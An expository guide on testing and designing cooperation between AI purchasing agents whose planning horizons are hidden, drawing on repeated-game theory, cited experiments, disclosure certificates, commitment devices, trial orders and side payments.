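Newer models have replaced most of those in these studies, but the problem remains. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Multi-Agent Coordination in Language Agents*, Tessera, Szecsenyi and colleagues (2026) put teams of agents in a survival game. At the hardest setting, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro earned similar shares of the reward for ordinary tasks (12% and 14%), but GPT-5.4 earned 4% of the reward for tasks that needed coordination, compared with Gemini's 17.5%.

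### When replies arrive late

Slow communication can make a patient agent behave like an impatient one. In *Cooperation Breakdown in LLM Agents Under Communication Delays* (Nishimoto, Asatani and Sakata, 2026), two agents played a Prisoner's Dilemma continuously for a minute. Each could change its move every second, but the change took effect only after a fixed delay. With both GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4, mutual cooperation fell substantially at delays of 5 and 10 seconds and partly recovered at 15 and 20. One agent took its partner's failure to retaliate as a sign of patience and chose to defect.

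A short calculation explains the initial fall. Suppose an agent in the standard game can defect for *k* rounds before its partner's punishment takes effect. It earns 4 in each of those rounds and 1 in every later round, so cooperating is at least as good if

3 ≥ 4(1−δᵏ) + δᵏ, that is, δᵏ ≥ 1/3.

If the punishment comes in the next round (*k* = 1), δ must be at least 1/3, as before. The minimum rises to 0.58 if the punishment comes after two rounds, 0.80 after five and 0.90 after ten. An agent with δ = 0.7 would therefore cooperate with a partner that responds in the next round and defect against one that takes five rounds to respond. Telling either agent the other's horizon wouldn't change that.

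By this calculation, cooperation should keep falling as the delay grows. Nishimoto and colleagues attribute the recovery to fewer chains of retaliation, since their agents tended to return to cooperating soon after a defection. The trial length may also have contributed, because with a 20-second delay, a defection and the reply to it take up 40 of the trial's 60 seconds. The researchers ran only ten trials per delay, and every agent's prompt described it as highly agreeable. A tester should run agents both at the delay they will face in use and with no delay.

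### Measuring each agent's horizon

The test starts by measuring each agent's horizon, because an agent may not act on the horizon stated in its prompt. *What is your discount factor?* (Tasdighi Kalat, Sankaranarayanan and Trivedi, 2024) shows how to work back from an agent's choices to the discount factors that would explain them. In its simplest example, an agent can take 1 point now and nothing afterwards, or nothing now and 1 point in every later round. For an agent with discount factor δ, the second option is worth δ/(1−δ), which exceeds 1 only if δ is above 1/2. The choice therefore shows whether the agent's δ is above or below 1/2.

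Larger problems work the same way. A finite number of switching points divides the values of δ into ranges, and a single policy is best throughout each range. The researchers' algorithm takes an agent's whole policy and returns every range in which that policy is best. Observing more choices can narrow the range but never reduce it to a single number.

A tester can ask questions that check whether an agent's discount factor, δ, meets the thresholds that matter, without estimating its exact value. In the standard game, cooperation needs δ of at least 1/3, so a good first question is whether the agent prefers 10 points now or 30 next round. To tell more patient agents apart, the tester can offer 10 points now or 20 after *n* rounds. The agent should wait if δⁿ is at least 1/2.

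| Rounds to wait for 20 points | The agent should wait if δ is at least |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 0.93 |
| 20 | 0.97 |
| 70 | 0.99 |

An agent that waits five rounds but not ten has a δ between 0.87 and 0.93.

The method assumes the agent maximises its discounted reward, and that the tester knows the rewards and can see the agent's complete policy. Tasdighi Kalat and colleagues also cover policies that are only near-optimal. Language models can depart from these assumptions in other ways. For example, Rios-Sialer and colleagues found sensitivity to the order in which options are presented. The tester should therefore ask each question in both orders and in several wordings, then check that the agent switches from waiting to not waiting only once as the delay grows. If it switches back and forth, no single δ describes its choices, and the tester should report how often it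 waits at each delay.

Detecting a private deadline requires a different test, because an agent that refuses to wait 20 rounds could be impatient or due to leave before then. The tester can tell these apart by raising the later reward. At δ = 0.9, an agent that will still be present should wait 20 rounds for anything more than about 8.2 times the immediate reward, whereas an agent that will leave sooner should refuse however large the later reward is. A planner that simulates fewer than 20 steps may also refuse every offer.

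The questions should resemble the agent's real work, such as a choice between a small delivery this week and a larger one next month. If another vendor supplies the agent, choices with real consequences are better evidence than answers about hypothetical points, because that vendor may benefit if its agent looks patient.

### Checking that cooperation is feasible

The tester next compares each agent's range of δ with the feasibility condition, δ ≥ (T−R)/(T−P), adjusted for any delay in punishment. If the whole range lies below the threshold for either agent, cooperation is infeasible and testing disclosure would waste runs. If the threshold falls inside the range, the tester needs to ask more questions near the threshold.

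The payoffs should come from the real system, including its bad weeks. For example, two agents with δ = 0.7 pass at the standard payoffs but fail in a lasting shortage that raises T, the payoff from padding, from 4 to 10. A test that used average payoffs would miss this failure.

### Four conditions

If cooperation is feasible, the tester runs the agents with equal horizons and with different horizons, trying each case both with the horizons disclosed and with them hidden.

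| | Horizons disclosed | Horizons hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Equal horizons | Condition 1 | Condition 2 |
| Different horizons | Condition 3 | Condition 4 |

All the horizons must pass the feasibility test, unlike the δ = 0 that Keppo and colleagues gave their short-sighted sellers. In the standard game, δ = 0.6 and δ = 0.99 would be suitable. Half of the equal pairs should then have δ = 0.6 and the other half δ = 0.99. If mixed pairs cooperate about as often as the average of these two groups, there is no sign that the mismatch itself reduces cooperation.

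In the disclosed conditions, each prompt should state both agents' horizons and say that the other agent has received the same statement. In the hidden conditions, a neutral passage of the same length should replace that statement, so that the conditions don't also differ in prompt length. All agents in the hidden conditions should also get the same realistic description of the partners they might meet, for example that 45% have long horizons. Otherwise, each model will rely on its own assumptions about its partners, and the test will partly measure those assumptions.

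A tester who wants more detail can add a condition from *TERMS-Bench* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of price negotiation against a simulated partner. The agent either infers its partner's hidden type, receives the probabilities that a perfect observer would calculate, or learns the actual type. An improvement from the first version to the second points to poor inference, and one from the second to the third shows how much the remaining uncertainty hurt performance. Any remaining shortfall comes from failing to act well on correct information. If two purchasing agents start cooperating as soon as they have accurate probabilities, they need better estimates of each other, and their firms may not have to disclose anything.

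Payoffs, delays and the length of the record should stay the same in every run. If agents talk or act in turn, each should go first in half of the runs, because Davidson and colleagues found an order effect.

### A scripted partner

The tester then replaces one agent with a program that plays tit-for-tat and cooperates in the first round. A program that always cooperates would be a poor choice, because a capable selfish agent should exploit it. The tester runs the test twice, first telling the remaining agent nothing about the program and then telling it exactly what the program will do. The tester then repeats both runs, replacing the other agent instead.

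If an agent cooperates with the program but not with its original partner, the cause lies in the partner or in how the two interact. If it defects even though it knows that the program plays tit-for-tat and its own δ is high enough, the cause is its policy or a failure to understand the task, not doubt about its partner.

An agent may also cooperate with a program whose strategy it knows but defect on a real partner whose long horizon it knows. It probably expects even patient partners to defect. Disclosing horizons can therefore fail even when the agent's beliefs cause the defection, because knowing that a partner is patient doesn't give the agent a reason to expect cooperation.

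Two more runs help rule out other mistakes. In the first, one copy of the model places both firms' orders, with instructions to maximise their joint profit. If it still pads the orders, the model is solving the ordering problem incorrectly. In the second, the tester pairs the agent with a program that always defects, because an agent that keeps cooperating with it would look like an ideal partner in every other test.

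### Reading the results

| Where cooperation fails | Most likely cause | What to check next |
|---|---|---|
| Only when horizons are hidden | Beliefs about the partner | Whether accurate probabilities restore cooperation |
| In mixed pairs, even when horizons are disclosed | Infeasibility, or policies that don't work together | The feasibility calculation with measured horizons and real delays, then the scripted partner |
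| In all four conditions | Competence or communication | One copy placing both orders, then a run with no delay and a fixed message format |
| In none of them, but in use | A difference between the test and real use | Partners, payoffs, delays and end dates in the logs |

The table is only a guide to where to look first. Agents that fail in all four conditions might understand the task but have learned to defect, which testing them with the scripted partner would reveal. A failure can also have more than one cause. If disclosure raises cooperation in mixed pairs from 30% to 60% while equal pairs reach 90%, beliefs explain only part of the failure.

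### How many runs

To count successes, the tester needs a rule fixed in advance, for example that a run succeeds if both agents cooperate in at least 90% of the rounds in its second half. Suppose 80% of runs succeed with disclosed horizons, and the tester wants to detect a fall to 60% when they are hidden. With a 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting the fall, each condition needs

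(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8×0.2 + 0.6×0.4) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78 runs,

or about 80. The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. With ten runs per condition, the tester would detect the fall less than one time in five. Detecting a smaller fall, from 80% to 70%, takes about 290 runs per condition.

Testing whether hiding horizons does more harm in mixed pairs than in equal pairs requires estimating an interaction, the difference between two differences, so random error from all four conditions affects the estimate. If hiding horizons lowers success from 80% to 60% in mixed pairs and leaves equal pairs at 80%, the sum in the formula's brackets rises from 0.40 to 0.72. Each condition then needs about 141 runs, or 564 in total.

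The runs must be independent. A hundred rounds between the same two agents count as one run, because one early defection can determine every later round. Agents must also carry no memory from one run to the next. Eighty runs with one prompt measure behavior only under that prompt, so the tester should spread them over several wordings and account for the similarity between runs that share a wording. With eight wordings of ten runs each and a correlation of 0.1 between runs that share a wording, the 80 runs provide about as much information as 42 independent ones.

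### What to log after release

Once the agents are in use, an operator can't repeat these experiments on outside partners and has to rely on its records. For each round, the log should contain:

- what the agent intended to do, what it actually did and what it observed of its partner's move, so that an accident doesn't pass for a defection;
- when each move took effect and when the other side could see it;
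- any promise either agent made about the move, and whether it kept it;
- whether a defection was unprovoked or answered an earlier one;
- both agents' model versions where known, the agent's own prompt version, and the number of rounds left before any known end date.

With these records, an operator can check whether cooperation drops after an upgrade, near the end of contracts, or with one vendor's agents. These patterns suggest a cause but don't prove it, because agents aren't paired at random. For example, if impatient agents lose their regular partners and keep looking for new ones, an operator's newest partners will seem less cooperative than the market as a whole.

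A good laboratory result may not carry over to real use, partly because partners differ. Testers often pair copies of one model, which can make coordination look better or worse than it would be with a different partner. When goals conflicted strongly, Yao, Zou and Hawkins found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 mini together earned 80% of the possible joint total, while pairs of copies earned 64% and 68%. In the maze task, by contrast, o3 did worse with a weaker OpenAI model than with a copy of itself. Success can also fall as agents are added. In a small experiment by Khatua and colleagues on 46 tasks, it fell from 69% with two agents to 47% with three and 30% with four.

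Real relationships between agents also last longer than most tests, involve larger losses, and include agents that vendors change without notice. An operator should therefore rerun the relevant test conditions after any upgrade to its own agent, and start with low stakes when a new vendor's agent joins the system.

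## Disclosing horizons and making commitments credible

In the standard game, agents can't solve the problem of hidden horizons simply by asking each other how patient they are, because a short-sighted agent gains by claiming to be patient. If an agent with δ = 1/4 convinces its partner that it is patient, the partner cooperates in the first round and the agent defects. The agent gets 4 in that round and 1 in every later round, for a discounted total of 4.33. If the partner knows the agent is short-sighted, both defect from the start and the agent gets 1.33. The agent therefore gains 3 points from the false claim, and its partner loses 1.

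Patient and impatient agents both have a reason to claim patience. A patient agent wants its partner to believe it is patient because lasting cooperation depends on that belief, and an impatient agent wants its partner to believe the same. If all of them make the claim in a marketplace where 45% of agents are patient (discount factor δ = 1/2) and the rest are impatient (δ = 1/4), an agent that claims to be patient still has only a 45% chance of being patient.

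### What unverified talk can do

Talk can still help agents whose horizons are long enough, because each also needs to know what the other intends. Andres (2024), in *Equilibrium selection in infinitely repeated games with communication*, calculates the lowest δ at which grim trigger does at least as well as constant defection, given a belief p that the partner plays grim trigger. With the standard payoffs, this minimum is 1/(1+2p), which is the belief threshold solved for δ instead of p. Andres assumes that players who can't talk set p at 1/2, so they need a δ of at least 1/2. If talk raises p to 0.9, the minimum falls to 0.357, and if they are certain, it falls to 1/3.

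Andres tested this with people who played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with a 75% chance of another round. When they could talk first, they cooperated more and thought their partners more likely to cooperate. But some doubt remained, because they still cooperated less when they stood to lose more from being exploited, which shouldn't matter to someone who is certain that their partner will cooperate.

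Everyone in that experiment knew the chance of another round, so the players doubted each other's intentions rather than horizons. Andres also cites an experiment by Boczoń and colleagues in which the benefit of talking faded when constant defection was the only equilibrium. Constant defection is also the only equilibrium for an agent with δ = 1/4, whatever its partner promises.

When horizons are hidden, talk can help agents choose between existing equilibria. In Maor and Solan's population with equal shares of agents at δ = 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, every kind of agent does best if the two more patient kinds cooperate. The agents can agree on that equilibrium without revealing anything about themselves. In the marketplace with 45% patient agents, no equilibrium has cooperation from the first round, so the agents cannot agree on one.

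Those agents could still start cooperating by taking turns, but each would rather go second. Torges notes in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict* that such problems are much harder to solve by talk alone than problems where both sides want the same outcome.

Even a promise between two patient agents is weak evidence that they will cooperate, because an agent that plans to defect would make the same promise. People respond to promises anyway. Language-model agents may be less reliable, since the coding agents that Khatua and colleagues studied often failed to do what they had said they would. An operator should check how often its own agent keeps its promises before relying on them.

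### Verified statements

An operator or an outside auditor can inspect an agent's objective, prompt and training settings, measure its horizon, and sign a statement of the result. The partner checks the signature before the first round. If two agents in the marketplace can both prove they have δ = 1/2, they can cooperate from the first round and get 6 each instead of 2.

*Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure* (DiGiovanni and Clifton, 2023) describes full unravelling, a classic result about this kind of disclosure. When agents can prove what they know, their partners treat silence as bad news, so everyone with good news discloses it. A silent agent in the marketplace would look short-sighted. The result can fail if proof is expensive, or if partners aren't sure that an agent can provide it. For example, a small vendor's agent might be patient but never have been audited.

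One certificate can be enough to start cooperation. Suppose agent A has proved that its δ is 1/2 and agent B has no certificate. As in the signalling example from Maor and Solan, B can show that it is patient by cooperating in round one while A defects. A gets 7 in total and B gets 3, so B still has a reason to get its own certificate, which would raise its total to 6.

Current protocols offer agents few ways to make such statements. In A2A, each agent publishes an Agent Card, a file that other agents can read before interacting with that agent. According to specification.website's *A2A agent cards*, version 1.0 requires the agent's name, description, version, skills, capabilities, connection details and data formats, while the provider's identity and a digital signature are optional. No listed field covers the agent's objective, its planning horizon or how long it expects to operate. According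 to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, version 1.0 also adds the times of creation and last change to each task. These show how long a task has taken, but not how long the agent will keep operating.

The omission is consistent with opacity, which the *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* lists among the protocol's principles. An operator could write "optimises over five years" in the card's description, but the claim would still be unverified, even in a standard format. Signing the card would show who published it and that nobody had altered it since, but not that the description was true.

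Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* includes a list of the protocol extensions that an A2A agent supports. Vendors could improve disclosure by defining an extension for a certified minimum discount factor, with the auditor's signature and an expiry date.

A certificate is only useful if the agent behaves as its settings suggest. Keppo and colleagues found that the same stated δ produced quite different behaviour in two models, so an auditor should certify measured behaviour as well as the prompt. The minimum δ required for certification should also allow for mistakes in certifying agents. If one certified agent in ten is short-sighted, the formula Andres uses gives a minimum of 0.357 instead of 1/3.

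### The costs of being known

Patience can be a weakness in bargaining. *From Design to Disclosure* (2024) considers relationships in which one side, if it learned the other's type, would set terms that left the other no better off than walking away. In some equilibria, the side with evidence about itself does worse than it would if it couldn't disclose that evidence.

A purchasing agent could face the same problem. Suppose its partner insists on padding every second order, starting now, while the agent orders honestly every week. The agent would get payoffs of 0, 3, 0, 3 and so on, and would do better to give in than to face endless mutual defection if its δ is above 1/2. At δ = 0.99, the arrangement is worth about 149 to the agent, against 100 for mutual defection. At δ = 0.4, the agent would refuse, because the arrangement is worth 1.43 and mutual defection 1.67.

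A partner that knows only that δ is at least 1/3 has enough information to cooperate, but it can't be sure its demand would succeed. Certificates should therefore state a minimum rather than an exact value. This also protects commercial secrets, because the partner learns whether the agent passed but nothing about the firm's targets. The platform should set the same minimum for everyone. If agents could choose how precise to be, a partner might take a vague statement as a sign that the agent was very patient and had something to lose by admitting it.

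A true statement can also mislead. *Strategic disclosure and epistemic manipulation in extensive games* (2026) gives an example in which player A judges each action by its worst possible outcome. Player B truthfully commits to one of its later moves, which rules out the outcome A feared, so A changes its choice and B gets 3 instead of 2. An operator could steer a partner in the same way by truthfully certifying that its agent has δ = 0.99 while leaving out that the agent's contract ends in two weeks. A rolling guarantee that the agent will stay for at least ten more weeks wouldn't solve this, because the operator would have to stop renewing it ten weeks before the end, which would reveal a date better left private.

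Operators can be selective about test results too. *Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (Dai, Fudenberg and Pei, 2026) models a sender who publicly commits to one experiment, then can run more in private and report only the results it likes. If the receiver is unsure enough about how many extra experiments the sender can run, and the sender could gain by being selective, the sender loses the full benefit of its public commitment. If a short-sighted agent passes a horizon test by luck one time in ten, twenty private tests would produce at least one pass 88% of the time. An auditor should run the tests itself, or require the operator to register each one before running it.

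### Settings that change after verification

An operator could have its agent certified at δ = 0.99 and shorten the horizon the next day. A cryptographic commitment scheme is a partial remedy. *Computational Extensive-Form Games* (2015) defines such a scheme for a single bit. The sender first hands over a string that fixes the bit without revealing it, and later reveals the bit and proves it is the original one. An operator could commit to its agent's whole configuration in this way and reveal it only in a dispute.

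That would prove only what the operator committed to, so someone, such as the company that hosts the agent, still has to check what it runs. The check has to be very reliable. *Commitment and Observability in Games* (1995) found that even slight noise in observing a first mover's choice removes the advantage of committing first. A partner that already expects a long horizon will attribute an occasional sign of a short one to noise. The operator can then shorten the horizon without losing the partner's trust, so the partner has no reason to trust the operator in the first place.

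The earlier signals about partners worked well at 99% accuracy because they described fixed discount factors. A horizon that an operator can edit in a prompt needs stricter monitoring than one set by training.

A notice period reduces the operator's temptation to change settings. If partners learn about a shorter horizon before it takes effect, they can defect in the first round under the new settings. The agent then gets 1 in that round instead of 4, and the operator gains nothing from the change.

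A verified record of past behaviour removes the need to inspect an agent's settings. In Cox's experiment with human players, cooperation rose when players saw each other's past play, even though the design gave them no chance to build a reputation. Cooperative records increased trust, and uncooperative ones didn't reduce it. However, agents that know others will see their records have a reason to make those records look good, and an agent with a private deadline can build a perfect record and then defect on its last order.

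### Paying agents to report truthfully

A platform could instead make honest reporting the most profitable choice. Cavallo, Parkes and Singh (2006), in *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State*, designed a mechanism for agents whose current situation is private. In one of their examples, a taxi dispatcher can't see where the drivers are, so drivers might lie about their locations to get more fares.

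In each round, every agent reports its situation, and the planner chooses the joint action with the highest expected total value. It then pays each agent the sum of the other agents' rewards for that round, calculated from their reports. Each agent's reward plus its payment equals the group's total, so each agent wants the planner to maximise that total. The planner can do so only if the reports are accurate.

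Suppose one crate of parts is left, worth 5 to agent A's factory and 8 to agent B's. If A reports its need truthfully, B gets the crate and the platform pays A 8, the crate's value to B. If A exaggerates its need and gets the crate, it gains parts worth 5 but receives no payment, because B gets nothing.

With n agents, these payments add up to n−1 times the value the group produces. A second version of the mechanism also charges each agent a fixed amount per round, based on what the others could expect to earn from the initial situation. Nothing an agent reports can change this charge, so reporting honestly is still its best strategy, and the payments balance on average. But an agent can now lose money by taking part. In one example, an agent earns 0.4 per round, receives whatever the other agent earns, and pays a charge of 0.5. If the other agent turns out to earn nothing, the first loses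 0.1 in every later round and would like to leave.

The mechanism doesn't solve the problem of hidden horizons. Every theorem in the paper assumes a common discount factor, including those for a version in which agents also report their initial beliefs. Without that assumption, an agent may want a different plan from the planner's even though its payments reflect the group's total. Suppose one plan brings the group 10 now and another brings 12 next round. A planner with δ = 0.9 values the second plan at 10.8 and chooses it. An agent with δ = 0.5 values it at 6, so it would gain by misreporting its situation if this led the planner to choose the first plan.

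The basic mechanism also needs a planner that knows how each agent's situation evolves and can enforce the joint action. A platform with that much power could enforce honest orders instead. The mechanism is more useful for dividing stock among agents with the same known horizon.

### Disclosing only to a partner that does the same

Sometimes an agent can't prove a useful fact without revealing a damaging one. DiGiovanni and Clifton illustrate this with two countries that are about to fight over territory. The first country offers a split without knowing whether the second is strong or weak. If it thinks the second is unlikely enough to be strong, it offers too little, and a strong second country fights. Inspectors could find out whether the second country is strong, but they would also discover its weak point, which the first could then attack. The strong country refuses the inspection and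 they go to war. A purchasing agent has a similar problem if the audit that proves its patience also shows how few parts its factory has in stock.

DiGiovanni and Clifton propose that each agent use a device whose disclosures and later actions depend on the other side's device. If the other side has submitted the agreed device, the agent's device reveals the agent's information and carries out the agreed action. Otherwise it reveals nothing to that side and punishes it. They prove that such devices can support any feasible outcome, including any efficient one, that gives each agent at least as much as it could expect under punishment.

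For hidden horizons, being able to bind future actions matters more than disclosure. If two agents can each commit to ordering honestly as long as the other has made the same commitment, neither has to be patient. Even at a discount factor of δ = 1/4, lasting cooperation is worth 4 and lasting defection 1.33. Commitment makes cooperation feasible where it wasn't before, and the agents need to learn each other's horizons only if the terms of the deal depend on them.

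A program that cooperates only with exact copies of itself would reject a differently written program that behaves the same way. DiGiovanni and Clifton therefore also designed a program that simulates its partner's program and cooperates if that program discloses and cooperates in return. Two such programs could simulate each other forever, so with a small probability ε each discloses or cooperates without completing the usual checks. A shared random signal makes both do this at the same time. A partner can exploit these moments, but its expected gain is at most about 0.08 points when ε = 0.01 and the highest payoff is 4.

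Sharing code is hard in practice because an agent has to prove that the code it shows is the code that controls it, and the code may reveal private information. DiGiovanni and Clifton suggest placing copies of both agents in a secure box, where they can read each other's code but report only their devices' decisions. The box deletes its contents if a copy tries to send out any other information that the other agent's device refused to disclose.

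DiGiovanni and Clifton wrote in 2023 that no existing AI system had the transparency and commitment abilities their theory requires. A neural network's commitments may exist only implicitly in its parameters, where another developer's agent can't read them. Torges expects developers to coordinate on rewards and training environments because they can't directly compare what their agents have learned. Designers today can learn more from this research about what to aim for than about how to achieve it.

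### Proving patience through the terms of a deal

An agent can also reveal its horizon through the deals it offers, without being inspected. Kartal (2018), in *Honest Equilibria in Reputation Games*, studied relationships in which one side's time preferences are private. She proved that these relationships always have an equilibrium that fully reveals those preferences and supports cooperation without any breach of trust.

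In Kartal's earlier working paper, *Building Trust in Relational Contracting*, an employer offers a worker a fixed wage, which a court can enforce, and a bonus for good results, which it can't. A patient employer can credibly promise a larger bonus because it has more to lose if the worker leaves. A short-sighted employer would like to promise the same bonus and then not pay it.

In the honest equilibrium, the short-sighted employer offers a small bonus from the start and pays it. The patient employer accepts low profits at first and delays the full bonus. Imitating the patient employer would mean giving up profit now for a later gain, which a short-sighted employer values less.

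The same method could work between a supplier and a buyer's agent that orders on credit. Suppose small orders earn the buyer 2 per round and aren't worth cheating on. Large orders earn it 4 per round if it pays. If it doesn't pay, it earns 12 once and the supplier stops trading with it. A buyer with δ = 0.65 would cheat on a large order, while a buyer with δ = 0.68 would pay.

| | Buyer with δ = 0.65 | Buyer with δ = 0.68 |
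|---|---|---|
| Small orders throughout | 5.71 | 6.25 |
| Large orders from the first round | 12 (doesn't pay) | 12.5 (pays) |
| Gain from large orders in the first round | 6.29 | 6.25 |
| Gain if large orders start one round later | 4.09 | 4.25 |

The patient buyer can earn the supplier's trust by giving something up at the start, for example by overpaying for its first order. If large orders began at once, it would have to give up at least 6.29 to deter the other buyer, which is more than the 6.25 it would gain. If they begin one round later, giving up 4.2 deters the buyer with δ = 0.65 and still leaves the buyer with δ = 0.68 better off. Kartal proves more generally that when two discount factors are close together, a sacrifice in the first period alone can't separate them, but a long enough delay before full cooperation always can.

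The buyer's first offer convinces the supplier that the buyer is patient, but the supplier must withdraw that trust if the buyer later stops making the expected sacrifices. An agent that updates by Bayes' rule can't do this once it has assigned a probability of exactly 1 to the buyer being patient, so its designer would need to add a separate rule for when the sacrifices stop. Both agents must also understand the sacrifice in the first offer as a signal of patience, which is far from certain if different vendors trained them.

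In Kartal's model, only one side has a hidden horizon, and it takes one of two values. Other kinds of private information can be harder to reveal. Malcomson (2015), in *Relational Incentive Contracts with Persistent Private Information*, found that when there is a continuous range of types that stay fixed over time, not every type can be revealed if the two sides then make the most of the relationship. Halac, in *Revealing the Value of Relationships*, found that some inefficiency is unavoidable when a principal hides how well it could do elsewhere. A buyer's agent that hides a rival supplier's offer may therefore be harder to trust than one that hides only its discount factor.

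## Changing stakes, payments and enforcement

A designer who can't find out the agents' horizons can still change what they stand to gain or lose. Smaller stakes in the first round can start cooperation between agents that know nothing about each other's patience. Payments, fines and binding agreements can do more, by making cooperation worthwhile for an agent that would otherwise abandon it.

### Starting with a small order

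Firms often try out a new supplier with a small order. Maor and Solan keep the stakes the same in every round, but their test extends easily to a trial first round played at a fraction k of the full stakes that apply from round two.

In the trial, cooperating costs an agent k points whatever its partner does, because it gets 3k instead of 4k, or 0 instead of k. If the partner also plays grim trigger, the agent then gets 3 instead of 1 in every later round, which is worth 2δ/(1−δ). If p is the probability of meeting such a partner, cooperating is at least as good as defecting when

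p · 2δ/(1−δ) ≥ k, that is, p ≥ k(1−δ)/(2δ).

This is the original belief threshold multiplied by k. An agent with δ = 1/2 needs a 50% chance of a cooperating partner at full stakes but only a 25% chance at half stakes.

The trial must also put off short-sighted agents. Suppose a share p of the agents have δ = 1/2, the rest have δ = 1/4, and nobody can tell them apart. An agent with δ = 1/4 could cooperate in the trial and defect in round two. If its partner is patient, it then gets 4 instead of 1, and those 3 extra points are worth 0.75 to it during the trial. On average, passing the trial is therefore worth 0.75p to a short-sighted agent and 2p to a patient one. The trial separates them if its cost lies in between:

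0.75p ≤ k ≤ 2p.

At p = 40%, k can be anything from 0.3 to 0.8. Cooperation fails at full stakes because a patient agent would lose 1 point by cooperating, for an expected gain of only 0.8. In a trial at half stakes, the patient agents cooperate and the others defect, so by round two each agent knows its partner's type. The 16% of pairs in which both agents are patient cooperate from then on. A patient agent expects a total of 2.4 instead of 2. Even the short-sighted agents do slightly better (1.43 instead of 1.33), because they exploit some partners in the trial.

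A trial at a tenth of full stakes would be too small to separate patient agents from short-sighted ones. A short-sighted agent would give up 0.1 points for an expected gain of 0.3, so it would cooperate too. Every agent would pass, and the patient ones would enter round two with the same 40% chance of a patient partner as before. They need a 50% chance before they cooperate at full stakes, so they would defect.

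A designer who knows p only roughly should choose a stake near the middle of the workable range. Half stakes, for example, work for any p from 25% to 67%. The range of workable stakes narrows as the two kinds of agent become more alike, and at discount factors of 0.3 and 0.36 it runs only from 0.9p to 1.125p. A trial also won't expose a patient agent with a private deadline, because that agent will pass the trial and order honestly until its last week.

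### When only one agent's horizon is in doubt

Suppose everyone knows that agent A has δ = 1/2, and only B's horizon is hidden. A short-sighted B can be sure that A will cooperate after a successful trial, so passing is worth the full 0.75 to B instead of 0.75p. The trial must therefore run at 75% of full stakes or more, but A will accept at most 2p of full stakes. If A thinks B is 30% likely to be patient, A's limit is 60%, and no single trial works.

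Raising the stakes gradually can still work. In each round, a short-sighted B compares the current stakes, which it would give up by cooperating, with three quarters of the next round's stakes. It will defect straight away as long as the stakes never rise by more than a third between rounds, as in a schedule of 43%, 57%, 76% and 100%. By cooperating in the first round, A gives up 0.43 points for a 30% chance of later gains of 1.45 points, or 0.435 on average, so it is just willing to begin.

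If the chance that B is patient is 25% or less, no schedule that makes every short-sighted B defect at once is worthwhile for A, because the stakes can't rise fast enough to make up for A's discounting. If A's δ is at least 3/4, a long enough schedule works however small that chance is.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) analyses the same trade-off for a manager and an employee, where the manager does not know how tempted the employee is to shirk. If the manager increases the employee's responsibilities too quickly, an employee who will eventually shirk waits to do so until there is more to gain. In equilibrium the stakes start small and rise gradually to their maximum, and cooperation is possible whatever mix of employees the manager faces.

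The agents may want to abandon a schedule once it starts to work. If B cooperates at 43% stakes, A concludes that B is patient, and both would gain by going straight to full stakes. But a short-sighted B that expects this will also cooperate at 43%, giving up 0.43 for a gain worth 0.75. Two earlier models, in which both partners are unsure of each other, suggest how much this matters. In *Starting small and renegotiation*, Watson (1999) required the plan to pass a strong test for renegotiation and found that this selects an equilibrium in which the partners start small. *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) doesn't impose that test. In its best equilibria, good and bad partners separate quickly, and good partners can cooperate however pessimistic they are at first. A platform should therefore set the schedule itself and not let the agents skip steps.

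Small first stakes can also help deter cheating in a marketplace where agents are able to switch partners. Hua and Watson describe a model by Ghosh and Ray in which every new relationship begins with less cooperation. An agent that cheats one partner and moves on to another has to go through this unprofitable stage again, even if the new partner doesn't know about the cheating.

### When small stakes cost more than they save

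Trials delay the gains from cooperation. In the standard game, agents with δ = 1/2 can cooperate at full stakes once p reaches 50%. A trial at half stakes would then lower the payoff of each agent in a patient pair by 1.5 points without benefiting them.

*Building trust* (Kartal, Müller and Tremewan, 2021) tested this trade-off with 684 students. In each round, a sender chose no, low, medium or high trust. The receiver could then return the trust, which benefited both, or betray it. In the baseline game, a sender earned 24 by choosing no trust. High trust earned the sender 56 if it was returned and 0 if it was betrayed, while low trust earned 32 if returned and 20 if betrayed. For comparison, other groups played a version in which senders could choose only no trust or high trust. One of the eight receivers in each group was a computer that always returned trust.

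The researchers calculated the share of human receivers who would have to be trustworthy for a sender to gain by choosing high trust immediately. They measured joint gains on a scale from 0, for no trust, to 1, for high trust returned in every round.

| Version of the game | Trustworthy share needed | Joint gains with graded trust | Joint gains with all-or-nothing trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 3.8% | 0.33 | 0.46 |
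| Larger losses from betrayal | 15% | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Smaller gains from returned trust | 23.8% | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| Smaller gains, and three computers that always betray | 41.7% | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Only the differences in the first and last rows were statistically significant. Graded trust helped where high trust was so risky that most senders wouldn't try it, and did harm where most would have taken the risk anyway.

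Receivers also seem to have imitated trustworthy partners. In the first round of the baseline game, human receivers returned low trust 59% of the time and high trust 24%. Even in that game, senders with the graded options did best by starting low and moving up. An agent that sets the size of its own first order may therefore start smaller than is best for the pair, which is another reason for the platform to set it.

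Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson give a similar warning about speed in *Starting Small*, a study of a Prisoner's Dilemma that people played only twice. They argue that the second round should have larger stakes than the first, but not too much larger. A trial order can also test whether a supplier is able to do the work, as it does in Rauch and Watson's *Starting Small in an Unfamiliar Environment* (1999), so a failed trial doesn't prove that the supplier has a short horizon.

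### Paying or fining a short-sighted agent

No trial can make an agent with δ = 1/4 cooperate for good, because it values lasting cooperation at 4 and immediate defection at 4.33. A payment can. If the agent receives s points in every round in which it cooperates, and its partner plays grim trigger, it does at least as well by cooperating when

(3+s)/(1−δ) ≥ 4 + δ/(1−δ), that is, s ≥ 1−3δ.

At δ = 1/4, the payment must be at least 0.25 a round. A patient partner still gains from paying this, since it keeps 2.75 points a round instead of the 1 it would get from mutual defection. But paying also makes defection more tempting for the partner, because it could pad its own order and keep the money. The partner will therefore continue voluntarily only if its own δ is at least 5/12 (about 0.42), compared with 1/3 without the payment. In general, such payments can sustain cooperation in this game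 if the two discount factors average at least 1/3.

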